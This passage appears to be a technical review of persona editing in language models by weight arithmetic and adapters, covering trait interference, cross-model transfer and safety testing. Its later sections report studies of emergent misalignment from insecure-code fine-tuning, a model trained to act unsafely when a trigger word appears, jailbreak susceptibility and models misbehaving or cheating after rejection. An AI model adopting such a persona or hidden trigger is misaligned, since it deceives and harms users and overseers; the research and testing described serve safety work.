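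Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis offer a partial explanation. Most of their adapters were close to orthogonal, but the humour adapters overlapped most with those for other styles, such as politeness. The training data may also have contributed. The humour models were fine-tuned on image captions, the formality models on Yahoo Answers and the simple-style model on children's stories. The humour classifier was trained on the same kind of captions as the humour models, so it could mistake a short or informal sentence for a funny one. If so, some of the apparent entanglement comes from classifier errors.

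The results also suggest that overlap in the weights partly reflects the source of the training text. The high and low fine-tunes for one style generally overlapped more than fine-tunes for different styles did, even though they were meant to be opposites. Both had usually been trained on parts of the same dataset. Of these pairs, the simplicity fine-tunes, which were trained on different datasets, overlapped the least.

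### How much a model can take

Sun and colleagues found that instruction following, measured with AlpacaEval, dropped once the five coefficients added up to more than 2.0. They tested coefficients from 0.1 to 0.5, so the drop appeared at 0.5 each, a total of 2.5. They therefore stopped at 0.4 in the main experiment.

Baines and colleagues combined five adapters at random strengths on the same Llama model and measured general knowledge with MMLU. Up to a total strength of around 2, there was probably little damage, and beyond that damage became much more likely. The total was only a rough guide, because the damage also depended on which adapters they used. Larger models tolerated strong edits better, so Baines and colleagues suggest that these models might take many more than five adapters at useful strengths.

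The two studies' agreement on a coefficient of 2 is partly a coincidence. A coefficient of 1 means one complete fine-tune in both studies, but the fine-tunes differ in how far they moved the weights and how strongly they changed the trait. One study changed all the weights and the other trained low-rank adapters. AlpacaEval and MMLU also test different abilities, and either could decline first.

Even within one study, edits whose coefficients have the same total can differ in size. For example, adding five vectors of length 1 with a coefficient of 0.4 each gives a total of 2.0. The resulting edit has length 1.33 if every pair of vectors has a cosine of 0.3, and 0.89 if the vectors are orthogonal. Adding a single vector of length 1 with a coefficient of 2.0 gives the same total but an edit of length 2.

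For Sun and colleagues' vectors, the sum of the coefficients may still be the right quantity to watch. If every vector contains the shared component $p$, this sum is the number of times $p$ is added to the model. One vector at 2.0 and five at 0.4 both add $2p$. If too much of the shared component is what makes the model fail, a single vector and a mix of five should fail at about the same total. The single-trait sweep can't test this because it stopped at 2.0 without showing a drop. For adapters that share less, the length of the combined edit may be the better guide.

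Whatever its cause, the limit makes each trait weaker as more are added. The high-extraversion vector raised the questionnaire score by 1.68 points at full strength. If the effect is linear, at a strength of 0.4 it would add about 0.67 points, and the high-agreeableness vector would add only 0.18.

### Why changing one trait changes another

An extraversion adapter that also makes a model more agreeable could do so for at least three reasons.

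The weight changes from fine-tuning for one trait may overlap with those that affect another, such as agreeableness. For instance, every persona fine-tune may add the same friendly conversational style. Two edits can also interact when combined, even if neither has a side effect alone.

The training data may link the traits. If the extraverts in the examples are also kind, the model learns both.

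Baines and colleagues point out that the Big Five traits are somewhat correlated in humans, so sociability and kindness may go together in people too. A model trained on human writing could learn this association before any persona training, and then generalise from sociable examples to kind behaviour even if the examples were neutral on kindness.

Much of the work on merging concentrates on overlap between adapters, and the evidence is mixed on whether reducing it helps. *Decouple and Orthogonalize* (2025), which tested merging partly on eight image tasks, found that accuracy dropped significantly when the adapters were less orthogonal, and it calls orthogonality decisive. In *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) forced adapters to stay strictly orthogonal when combined, for example to generate an object in a particular style. This ruled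 out direct interference, but the concepts did not separate as earlier work had suggested they would. The second result is more relevant here because personality traits, like an object and its style, have to appear in the same output, while the eight image tasks are separate. It suggests that Sun and colleagues' proposal to construct orthogonal personality vectors may not keep the traits separate.

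A small cosine between adapters with different random initializations does not rule out overlap. *Mostly Reading* (2026) compared 11,175 pairs of adapters, each trained on a document, and found an average cosine of 0.0066, nearly four times what identical training signals would give.

Merging also requires deciding how to treat what the adapters have in common. In *On the Representation Geometry of LoRA Model Merging*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a trade-off between two ways of decomposing adapter updates. SVD mainly captures what the adapters share, while CUR better preserves what is specific to each task. Combining the two improved merging on vision and language benchmarks. For personas, the specific part probably deserves more weight, since the shared part may be an unwanted style.

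To separate the causes, one could train extraversion adapters on three versions of the same data. In the first, the extraverts are friendly. In the second, they are friendly and unfriendly equally often, and in the third they are unfriendly. A fourth adapter would learn introversion from balanced data. The table shows how each cause, acting alone, would change agreeableness, assuming that the shared style and the association in people both favour it:

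| Cause | Friendly extraverts | Balanced extraverts | Unfriendly extraverts | Balanced introverts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared component | Rises | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Link in the training data | Rises | No change | Falls | No change |
| Association learned from people | Rises | Rises | Rises | Falls |

The balanced adapters are the most informative. If extraversion and introversion training both raise agreeableness, the training recipe is the likely cause, and a no-trait control adapter should show the same increase. If they move agreeableness in opposite directions, the association was probably already in the starting model. Real results would mix these causes, so the experiment would need several random seeds and a measurement of each effect's size. Testing whether two edits interact requires a separate comparison of the combined model with the starting model and with each edit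 alone.

A first check that requires no training is to prompt the unedited model to be extraverted, without mentioning kindness, and score its agreeableness. The weights haven't changed and there is no persona dataset, so any increase reflects either an association the model already had or the judge's tendency to rate sociable answers as kind.

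## Applying a persona to a different model

Fine-tuning a separate set of personas for every model is expensive, so it would help if a weight difference from one model also worked on another. A company with a Korean chat model could then make it more extraverted by adding a difference that someone else had trained in English.

Each entry of the weight difference is added to one weight in the target model, so the two models need weight matrices of the same shapes. A matrix that takes 4,096 inputs in Llama-3.1-8B has no counterpart in Qwen3.5-4B, whose layers take 2,560.

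The models also need a common ancestor, because a weight in a given position has to serve the same function in both. The two-unit network from earlier, $f(x) = \max(0, b_1x) + \max(0, b_2x)$, gives the same outputs with weights $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$. Suppose fine-tuning the first version to respond more strongly to positive inputs changes its weights by $(0.5, 0)$. Its output for $x = 2$ rises from 2 to 3. Adding the same change to the second version instead lowers the output for $x = -2$ from 2 to 1 and leaves the output for $x = 2$ unchanged.

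For two fine-tunes of the same starting model, the merged weights are

$$\theta = \theta_{\text{start}} + \alpha\,\tau_{\text{target}} + \beta\,\tau_{\text{persona}},$$

where $\tau_{\text{target}}$ is everything the target model learned after it split from the common ancestor. Setting α and β to 1 adds the whole persona to the finished target model.

### What the target model gives up

Sun and colleagues tested this on role-playing characters, on Korean and Chinese chat models, and on a model that reads images. All the targets came from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model on which they had trained their personality vectors. They set α to 0.6 and β to 1.4, which is the same as

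$$\theta = \theta_{\text{target}} - 0.4\,\tau_{\text{target}} + 1.4\,\tau_{\text{persona}} .$$

So the merge adds a persona at 140% of its trained strength and removes 40% of the target's own fine-tuning. Sun and colleagues give no reason for these weights, 1.4 and 0.6. They add up to 2.0, and the five-trait merges lost instruction following above that total, so the aim may have been to make the persona as strong as possible within that limit. But the limit came from adding personality vectors to each other, and it could be different for a Korean or vision fine-tune.

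After merging, the Korean model followed instructions slightly worse on a version of AlpacaEval translated into Korean, and the vision model lost a little accuracy on MMBench, a test of image understanding. Neither loss changed much with the merging coefficient. A loss caused by the persona vector would probably grow with the coefficient, so the weakening of the target's own fine-tuning may be responsible. Testing a model with α = 0.6 and β = 0 would settle this, and would also show how much of any change in personality comes from the weakening alone.

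### A sociable Beethoven

For the role-playing test, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on Character-LLM, a dataset for playing characters such as Beethoven, Newton and Voldemort. Adding the high-extraversion vector raised the Beethoven model's extraversion score from 2.4 to 3.9.

The gain of 1.5 points at a strength of 1.4 is a somewhat weaker effect than in the original Llama, where the same vector raised the score by 1.68 points at full strength. The shift is still large, and pulling the character back towards the original model explains little of it. The original model scored 2.80, so moving 40% of the way towards it would add only about 0.16 points if the score changed linearly.

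Some sample answers express the added trait in the character's voice. With low conscientiousness added, Voldemort no longer boasts of his meticulous strategy and instead announces that "plans are for the weak." But the answers also seem to lose some of the character. When asked whether she worries a lot, the original Hermione mentions Ron, Harry and the mission to defeat Voldemort. The less neurotic Hermione calls herself a planner who likes to be prepared, which many people could say. The original Beethoven explains that he would rather compose than go to social gatherings, while the extraverted one calls himself "a social butterfly" and doesn't mention music in that answer.

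A few printed answers are too few to establish a pattern, and in another answer the extraverted Beethoven calls himself a master of his craft. The loss is still plausible because the merge keeps only 60% of the character's weight difference. A quiz about each character's life, given before and after merging, would detect a loss that the questionnaire would miss.

### Korean and Chinese

The personality vectors came entirely from English dialogues. Sun and colleagues added them to a Korean and a Chinese fine-tune of Llama and repeated the questionnaire, using a Korean version of it for the Korean model:

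| | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean, high vector | 4.60 | **3.38** | 4.44 | 4.33 | 3.13 |
| Korean, unmerged | 4.46 | 4.00 | 3.15 | 3.89 | 2.58 |
| Korean, low vector | 3.10 | 2.38 | 3.00 | 2.56 | 2.25 |
| Chinese, high vector | 4.90 | 4.67 | 3.75 | 4.22 | 4.00 |
| Chinese, unmerged | 3.32 | 3.20 | 2.25 | 3.11 | 1.43 |
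| Chinese, low vector | 3.20 | 2.11 | 2.13 | 2.22 | **2.00** |

Of the 20 merged models, 18 moved in the intended direction. In the two exceptions, shown in bold, the vector for high conscientiousness made the Korean model less conscientious, and the vector for low neuroticism made the Chinese model more neurotic.

Four of the 18 successes are shifts of 0.15 points or less. Each trait has only eight to ten questions, so a one-point change in the rating of one or two answers would be enough to produce them.

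Comparing the high and low versions of each model is a better test, because both have the same 40% weakening and any shared component of the vectors largely cancels. The transfer looks more reliable on this comparison, since the high version scored higher than the low one in all ten cases. The average gap was 1.32 points for Korean and 1.98 for Chinese, compared with 2.78 for the English fine-tunes at a strength of 1. The vectors therefore lost a good part of their effect in transfer even at a higher strength, although the change of questionnaire may account for some of the difference in Korean.

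The weakening may also explain the Chinese exception. The original Llama scored 2.57 on neuroticism, so moving the Chinese model 40% of the way back would raise its score from 1.43 to about 1.9 even without the persona vector. It doesn't explain the Korean exception, because the original model scored 3.65 on conscientiousness and the same move would lower the Korean score only to about 3.9.

Sun and colleagues conclude that the vectors encode personality traits and not just English expressions. That seems right, since a vector that only made certain English words more likely would have little effect on a Korean interview. However, they used only one model per language, and their only evidence is how the models describe themselves. They also didn't ask Korean readers to judge the responses, and those readers might expect an extravert to talk differently from one in the English training dialogues.

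### Feelings about photographs

The vision model combines a language model with an image encoder and a small network that converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can use. Sun and colleagues added the personality vectors to the language model and left the other two parts unchanged.

The test photographs came from a dataset of Flickr users with known Big Five scores. Each of the ten personas was tested on images that users with a matching score had liked, 200 in all. The high and low versions of the model each answered a question about how the scene made them feel, and ten people judged which answer was more favourable. The models tended to respond more favourably to images that matched their assigned personality.

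With 20 images per persona, each result is weak evidence. If the two versions were equally likely to win, a split of 14 to 6 or wider would still occur about 12% of the time. Half of the results could also arise because a high-extraversion model is more enthusiastic about every photograph. The images liked by introverts are the informative ones, because the low-extraversion model should win on those.

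The encoder didn't change, so it is safer to say that the persona changed what the model wrote about an image than to say, as Sun and colleagues do, that it steered the model's understanding of images. The result is still useful to anyone who wants a consistent character in an assistant that handles both text and pictures.

### From the assistant back towards the base model

Developers make a chat model by fine-tuning a base model, which has only learned to continue text, to follow instructions and answer as an assistant. The trait adapters in *Persona Cartography* were trained on top of such chat models, so they might work only by modifying a character the model already has.

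Baines and colleagues tested this by averaging the weights of the base and instruction-tuned versions of a model and adding the adapters to the result:

$$\theta = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{instruct}} + \tau_{\text{persona}} .$$

The adapters still worked at λ = 0.25, a quarter of the way from the base model to the instruct model. Results got worse closer to the base model, but the test may have failed there because it used multiple-choice questions, which a model without instruction tuning may not answer properly whatever its personality.

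This is encouraging for transfers between related models, because it means the adapter doesn't need the exact weights it was trained on. It is less clear whether the adapters work on a model without assistant training. Behaviour can change abruptly when interpolating between two models' weights, so a model with a quarter of the instruction tuning may have much more than a quarter of the assistant's manner. Below λ = 0.25, researchers could replace the questionnaire with the start of a written conversation for the model to continue, and have a judge score the continuation. Baines and colleagues also leave open whether their adapters would work on a model already fine-tuned to a very different character, which is closer to what happened with Beethoven.

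When two models have no common ancestor, researchers usually have to reuse the training recipe instead of transferring the weights. The hardest case for Baines and colleagues was Talkie, the model trained only on pre-1930 text. The teacher model had to remove anything that didn't exist by 1928 from the training questions while keeping the everyday decision behind each one. Even then, some ideas did not carry over. When someone with a deadline the next day asked how to stay composed, the unedited model recommended "thinking calmly and seriously of death." Gaps like this may be one reason only some of the adapters worked.

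### Prompted and trained personas

A persona prompt can be used on models that don't share a base model, because any model that can read the prompt can try to follow it. If prompting and fine-tuning had the same effect inside a model, results about prompted personas would also apply to fine-tuned ones. The evidence on whether the effects are the same appears to conflict.

Sun and colleagues found that the hidden states (the activations at each layer) of a fine-tuned model and a prompted one have a cosine similarity above 0.90.

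In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had a model choose between pairs of tasks thousands of times and calculated from the choices how much it valued each task. They then trained a probe, which is a fixed weighted sum of the model's activations, to predict those values. On Gemma-3-27B, a probe trained on the ordinary assistant also gave useful predictions for six prompted personas. For an evil persona, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.24 with the persona's values. The assistant's own values had a correlation of −0.15 with the evil persona's, so the probe was not simply predicting the assistant's preferences.

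They then fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B into a sadist, which chose the harmful task in 78% of pairs and rarely refused. Probes trained on the sadist and the assistant predicted the values of the persona they were trained on with correlations of 0.71 and 0.94, respectively. But the assistant's probe had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's values, and the sadist's probe had a correlation of 0.05 with the assistant's.

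The two measures can disagree because most of a hidden state has nothing to do with persona. It also carries the topic, the grammar and the position in the sentence. Suppose that every hidden state has a common part of length 10 and a perpendicular preference part of length 1. For a helpful task, the preference part is +1 in the assistant and −1 in the sadist, and for a harmful task the signs are reversed. The cosine between the two personas' hidden states for the same task is then

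$$\frac{10^2 - 1^2}{10^2 + 1^2} = 0.98 .$$

A probe that measures only the preference part would give a correlation of −1 across the tasks, so a raw similarity above 0.90 is compatible with completely opposite preferences.

Subtracting the original model's activations first removes most of the common part. *Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space*, the unpublished draft, did this for 134 traits on Qwen3.5-4B. The shifts caused by training and by prompting had an average cosine of 0.60 when the trait was the same and 0.34 when it was different. The two methods evidently have something specific to the trait in common, but a good deal differs. They also don't simply add. If the prompt alone moves the activations by 1.00 in the trait's direction, the adapter alone moves them by 0.70 and both together by 1.18, as one might expect if they partly do the same job. (The prompts and the training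 data came from the same character descriptions, which may make the two look more alike than they would otherwise.)

The sadist result is also weaker evidence of a difference than it looks, for several reasons:

- **The baseline.** Gilg and colleagues compare the sadist's −0.10 with the typical range of 0.4 to 0.7 for prompted personas. The fairer comparison is with the correlation between the sadist's values and the assistant's. The sadist's preferences among topics were roughly the reverse of the assistant's, so if that correlation was, say, −0.5, a score of −0.10 would be a substantial improvement on it.
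- **The model.** The prompted results come from Gemma and the sadist from a much larger Qwen model. Adding the preference direction to Gemma's activations gave almost complete control over its choices, while the same method did nothing comparable on Qwen even without a sadist.
- **The prompt.** The fine-tuned sadist also had a sadist prompt while its preferences were being measured, so the experiment compares an ordinary assistant with training and prompting together.

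Another of their experiments suggests the opposite. They took eleven characters that other researchers had trained into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with adapters and applied a probe trained on the unmodified model. With the best layer chosen for each character, the probe beat the baseline for all eleven. For a character trained to hide malice in helpful-sounding advice, the baseline was −0.14 and the probe reached 0.25, nearly the same as for the prompted evil persona on Gemma. So a persona trained into the weights can share the assistant's preference direction about as well as a prompted one.

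The sadist could differ because of its training data, the size of the model or how far the fine-tuning moved the weights. Gilg and colleagues suggest that a smaller model may have to represent different personas' preferences along the same directions, while a larger one can keep them separate. To test whether the training matters, one could apply the assistant's probe to Qwen in three further conditions: prompted as a sadist, fine-tuned as one without the prompt, and both. If the probe works on the prompted sadist but fails on the fine-tuned one, each relative to its own baseline, fine-tuning produces something that prompting does not.

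## Checking what a merge does to safety

Editing a model's personality can change which requests it refuses, even if its maker only wanted it to be friendlier or calmer. Trait scores and general-knowledge tests don't measure this, so a merged model needs separate safety tests.

### Trait adapters and harmful requests

*Persona Cartography* tested its adapters on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with two benchmarks. CoCoNot measures how often a model complies with harmful requests. WildJailbreak includes jailbreaks, which are harmful prompts written to get past a model's safety training, and harmless prompts that an overcautious model might refuse.

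Lowering agreeableness made the model comply with more harmful requests, even though agreeable people find it hard to say no. The constitution for this trait covered altruism as well as trust and compliance, and the altruism apparently had the larger effect on refusals. A narrower version of the trait might behave differently. For example, models fine-tuned only for warmth can become easier to jailbreak.

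Raising agreeableness made jailbreaks succeed less often, but the model also refused more harmless prompts. Raising conscientiousness reduced successful jailbreaks slightly and hardly changed how often the model refused harmless prompts. When Baines and colleagues combined the two amplifiers and adjusted their strengths, fewer jailbreaks succeeded and refusals of harmless prompts rose only a little.

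The cause of this improvement is unclear. The conscientiousness adapter hardly affects refusals on its own, so if the adapters' effects were additive, it could not undo the refusals that the agreeableness adapter causes. Either the merge did better because it used less of the agreeableness adapter, or the two adapters interact helpfully. Testing the agreeableness adapter alone, at the strength it had in the merge, would distinguish these explanations.

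Raising agreeableness may also make a model more sycophantic. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) tested 13 small open models playing 275 personas, using prompts designed to elicit sycophancy. In nine of the models, the more agreeable personas were significantly more sycophantic, with correlations of up to 0.87. Han and colleagues found almost no effect when they prompted models to be agreeable, so the effect depends on the models and the test. Anyone who raises agreeableness to prevent jailbreaks should also measure sycophancy.

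### Calmer wording or better behaviour

Baines and colleagues' adapter for suppressing neuroticism reduced the frustration in Gemma-3-27B's replies to impossible puzzles. The judge read only the replies, so the adapter could have made the model's wording calmer without changing anything else.

*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) checked for this with its own adapters. It gave the unedited model and each adapted model the same conversation histories, which the unedited model had generated, and used probes to estimate frustration and desperation from the activations. In the unedited model, rejection raised the frustration reading by 1.2 standard deviations and the desperation reading by 1.4. Every adapter lowered both readings, and every adapted model misbehaved less. One adapter cut the misbehaviour rate by 16 percentage points, from about 65%.

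These adapters changed the models' behavior as well as their wording. But most of the improvement was general rather than a better response to rejection, since the adapted models also misbehaved less after neutral histories. The same test would be worth running on a neuroticism adapter, because a model that sounds calm while it cheats on a task is harder to supervise than one that sounds upset.

### A harmful persona from narrow training

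A merge can also include a harmful persona that nobody intended to train. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answers unrelated to code. Broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data is called emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that most of the effect disappeared when the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course, so the implied intent behind the code evidently mattered more than the code itself.

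In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) tested whether the training method matters too. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same data with a rank-32 adapter and with full fine-tuning, then asked the trained models eight open-ended questions that did not mention code. An answer counted as misaligned if a judge gave it less than 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The table gives the share of misaligned answers from the chat version of the model. The first row pools four training runs, and the other rows come from one run each.

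| Training data | Adapter | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 3.4% | 0.3% |
| Bad medical advice | 25.1% | 22.1% |
| Good medical advice | 0.25% | 1.0% |

With insecure code, the adapter produced about ten times as many misaligned answers as full fine-tuning. The effect appeared in four of five adapter runs. With bad medical advice, where the harm is obvious in the text, both methods produced a badly misaligned model.

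Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank adapter has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so training strengthens a bad persona that the model already has and that also writes insecure code. They suggest that full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn the narrow skill alone. In line with this, the misalignment rate fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64. But the higher-rank adapters also fitted the training data more closely, so rank may not be the only cause. In the 7B and 14B versions of the model, the rate was about 2% or lower at every rank.

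This result is relevant to merging because most persona adapters are low-rank. But the effect depended on the training data, and adapters trained on secure code produced far fewer misaligned answers, so the result doesn't show that a low-rank extraversion adapter is dangerous. Baines and colleagues also trained the adapters at rank 64 and then reduced them to rank 1, which is different from training at rank 1.

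### Which findings concern the weights

Drake and Eberstadt estimated an activation direction for the bad persona by subtracting the average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned ones. They then used it in three ways:

- **Ablation.** They removed the direction from the activations of a model trained on bad medical advice as it answered. The misalignment rate fell from 21.4% to 9.8%, while removing a random direction left it at about 22%.
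- **Transplant.** They added the direction from one fine-tune to the activations of another model that shared only its pretraining. This produced 2.83% misaligned answers, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. The average covers three training runs, because a fourth produced too few misaligned answers to estimate a direction.
- **Steering during training.** They pushed the activations away from the direction throughout full fine-tuning on bad medical advice. The misalignment rate *rose* from 19.2% to 28.4%. In the 7B model it rose from 24.2% to 49.7%, and random directions did not raise it in either model.

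The last result makes sense if training compensates for the steering. Suppose fitting the bad advice requires a persona strength of 1, and the steering subtracts 0.5 throughout training. The weights then have to supply 1.5, and all of it remains when training ends and the steering stops.

All three experiments edit activations, so they are only indirect evidence about weight arithmetic. When someone subtracts a weight difference from a finished model, no training follows that could compensate for the change, so the steering result does not imply that the subtraction will backfire. The result could matter if someone subtracts a bad persona and then fine-tunes the model on similar data.

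Two of their other measurements do concern weights. The first is how much of a weight change lies along the persona direction, compared with chance. For a unit direction $\hat p$ and an update $\Delta W$ to a matrix with $d$ outputs, this is

$$\frac{\lVert \hat p^\top \Delta W\rVert^2}{\lVert\Delta W\rVert_F^2 / d}.$$

For the chat model's insecure-code adapter, the ratio was 3.7, compared with 1.7 for a secure-code adapter and about 1.4 for full fine-tuning on either kind of code. The difference is clear, but because $d$ is 5,120, a ratio of 3.7 means that only about 0.07% of the update's squared length lies along the persona direction. The difference did not appear when the measurement used a persona direction built without any misaligned fine-tune.

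For the second measurement, they kept only the largest components of the full fine-tune on bad medical advice and tested the resulting model. As they restored more components, misalignment rose gradually to near the original rate. The harmful behaviour was therefore spread over many directions in the weights, whereas the trait adapters still worked at rank 1. Subtracting one or two directions from this model's weights would probably leave most of the misalignment.

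### A persona that exists before fine-tuning

Nadaf looked for the bad persona in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. He ran the same answers through the model twice, once with a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with a prompt that described the speaker as cautious. Since only the description changed, it had to be the source of any differences in the activations. In each of four subjects (medicine, finance, sport and code), four directions captured the main differences. The sets of directions for different subjects overlapped by 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, while random sets would overlap by about 0.0008.

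Removing these persona directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Removing random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to the original model's activations, without any fine-tuning, produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. However, the model trained without the persona directions also failed to learn the bad advice, so removing them may have left it unable to play any reckless character.

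This seems to conflict with Drake and Eberstadt's steering result, but removal and steering are different operations. Removal sets the persona's strength to zero whatever the weights produce, so training can't compensate by strengthening the persona. Nadaf notes that Drake and Eberstadt also tried removal at two other model sizes, and that misalignment fell in both.

Editing the weights along these directions did not work. Nadaf prevented the weights from changing along them during training, and the misalignment rate was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without this constraint. Three edits to finished models also failed. One subtracted the persona component from the weight changes of three misaligned models, but the component made up only 0.3% of each weight change, and subtracting it did not reduce misalignment. After another edit, adding the persona direction to the activations brought the behaviour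 back at the same dose as in the unedited model.

A plausible explanation is that an early layer can write a signal in one direction, which later layers convert into the persona's direction. Deleting the persona's direction from the weight changes then leaves the original signal intact. Nadaf's three edits all relied on the assumption, evidently wrong, that the weights write the persona along the same direction in which it appears in the activations. The tests also used the probabilities of prepared answers instead of judging new ones.

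Nadaf's results are therefore evidence against using an activation direction to choose which part of a weight difference to subtract. They do not rule out subtracting the whole difference of a separate harmful fine-tune, as Ilharco and colleagues did for toxicity. That method requires the harmful fine-tune to resemble the damage in the model being repaired, and the evidence that it does is mixed. The activation changes in Nadaf's three misaligned models, trained on medical, financial and sports advice, had a similarity of 0.90. But Drake and Eberstadt found similarities of 0.03 to 0.27 among personas from four kinds of data, and ablating the insecure-code direction did not reduce misalignment from bad medical advice.

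Part of the disagreement comes from how similarity is measured. Drake and Eberstadt first rescaled the activations so that directions with a lot of ordinary variation did not dominate. This reduced the similarity between the financial and sports personas from 0.57 to 0.04. An engineer who doesn't know which data misaligned a model should therefore not assume that fine-tuning on other harmful data will produce the right thing to subtract.

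### Whether safety occupies its own part of the weights

*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025), an ICLR 2026 paper, found no weight directions specific to safety in five Llama and Qwen models. Such directions would make subtraction easier, because an editor could protect or restore them. Weight directions that strengthened safe behaviour also strengthened useful behaviour, and prompts with different safety implications activated overlapping representations. The paper concludes that defences based on isolating a safety subspace face fundamental limits.

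This is compatible with Nadaf's result, because a model can have recognisable persona directions that it also uses for other things. Nadaf's directions, for instance, overlapped substantially with the one associated with the ordinary assistant. Edits can still be useful despite this entanglement. Damirchi and colleagues greatly reduced toxicity in Llama-2-7B while only slightly weakening its other abilities. But because of the entanglement, an editor should expect some unwanted effects and measure them.

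If subtraction harms the model too much, a little more training may work better. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, restored the alignment of a misaligned model by fine-tuning it on a few hundred harmless examples. Another option is to change the original training data. When Drake and Eberstadt added a statement to the insecure-code examples saying that the user had requested the code for a legitimate security exercise, misalignment fell from 4.75% to zero. This requires access to the training run, which someone who downloads a finished adapter does not have.

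### The missing averaging experiment

None of these studies averages the weights of a misaligned fine-tune with those of an aligned one and reports the misalignment rate at different mixing ratios, which would directly test whether merging dilutes a harmful persona.

Nadaf came closest by adding together four adapters, each trained on harmful data from a different subject, and measuring how much the sum raised the log-probability of prepared misaligned answers. The sum raised it less than three of the four adapters did individually. A model trained on a mixture of *harmless* data scored almost the same as the sum (115.2 and 115.6), so the measure mostly reflects fine-tuning in general and can't establish whether the merged model was safe.

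Drake and Eberstadt's two medical adapters would suit an averaging experiment, since they start from the same model and use the same recipe. The chat model gave 25.1% misaligned answers with the bad adapter and 0.25% with the good one. The table shows two simple predictions for blends of the two:

| Share of the bad adapter | If the rate changes evenly | If the log-odds change evenly |
|---|---|---|
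| 0 | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| 0.25 | 6.5% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 12.7% | 2.8% |
| 0.75 | 18.9% | 9.0% |
| 1 | 25.1% | 25.1% |

The predictions differ by a factor of more than four at the midpoint, so a few hundred answers per blend should be enough to distinguish them. A sudden switch is also possible. Wu and colleagues saw one when they blended a reasoning model with a direct-answer model. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* found a gradual change between models with weaker and stronger safety training, but neither had a harmful persona.

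The experiment also needs a control for dilution. If an equal average of the two adapters is no safer than the starting model plus half of the bad adapter's weight change, the good adapter has not improved safety. Suitable adapters are already public in hasiburrahman's *personality-vectors-ckpt* on Hugging Face, which has six persona adapters for each of two models, with a normal and a misaligned version of each persona.

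### Tests for a merged persona

Some harmful personas appear only in certain contexts, so a model can pass a safety test and still be unsafe. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) gave a personality test to a model trained to act unsafely when its system prompt contains an invented word. The model scored low on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy when the word was absent. All three scores rose almost to the top of the scale when it was present, while agreeableness and conscientiousness fell.

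The format of the question also affects the results. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misaligned models usually gave worse answers to plain questions than to the same kind of question in a template or in JSON, a structured data format. Drake and Eberstadt's insecure-code adapters gave misaligned answers 4.8% of the time in plain text and 2.1% of the time when trained and tested with the chat format.

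A basic set of tests for any merged persona would be:

1. **Test every ingredient first.** Run the tests below on the starting model, each fine-tune alone and a control adapter at the same total strength. One bad ingredient is much easier to find before the merge.
2. **Test harmful and harmless requests together.** A model that refuses everything would pass a test that used only harmful ones.
3. **Push back on correct answers.** Count how often the model gives in or apologises for a mistake it didn't make.
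4. **Ask open-ended questions unrelated to the training data, many times.** If 0.5% of answers are misaligned, 100 independent samples will miss the problem 61% of the time, and 800 will miss it about 2% of the time.
5. **Change the context.** Repeat the questions in plain text, in the chat format, under several character prompts and with phrases from the fine-tuning data.
6. **Use identical conversation histories.** Compare what the models do next, especially after failure or criticism, as well as how calm they sound.
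7. **Repeat the tests at nearby strengths.** If a small change in α sharply raises the rate of harmful answers, the chosen setting has too little margin.
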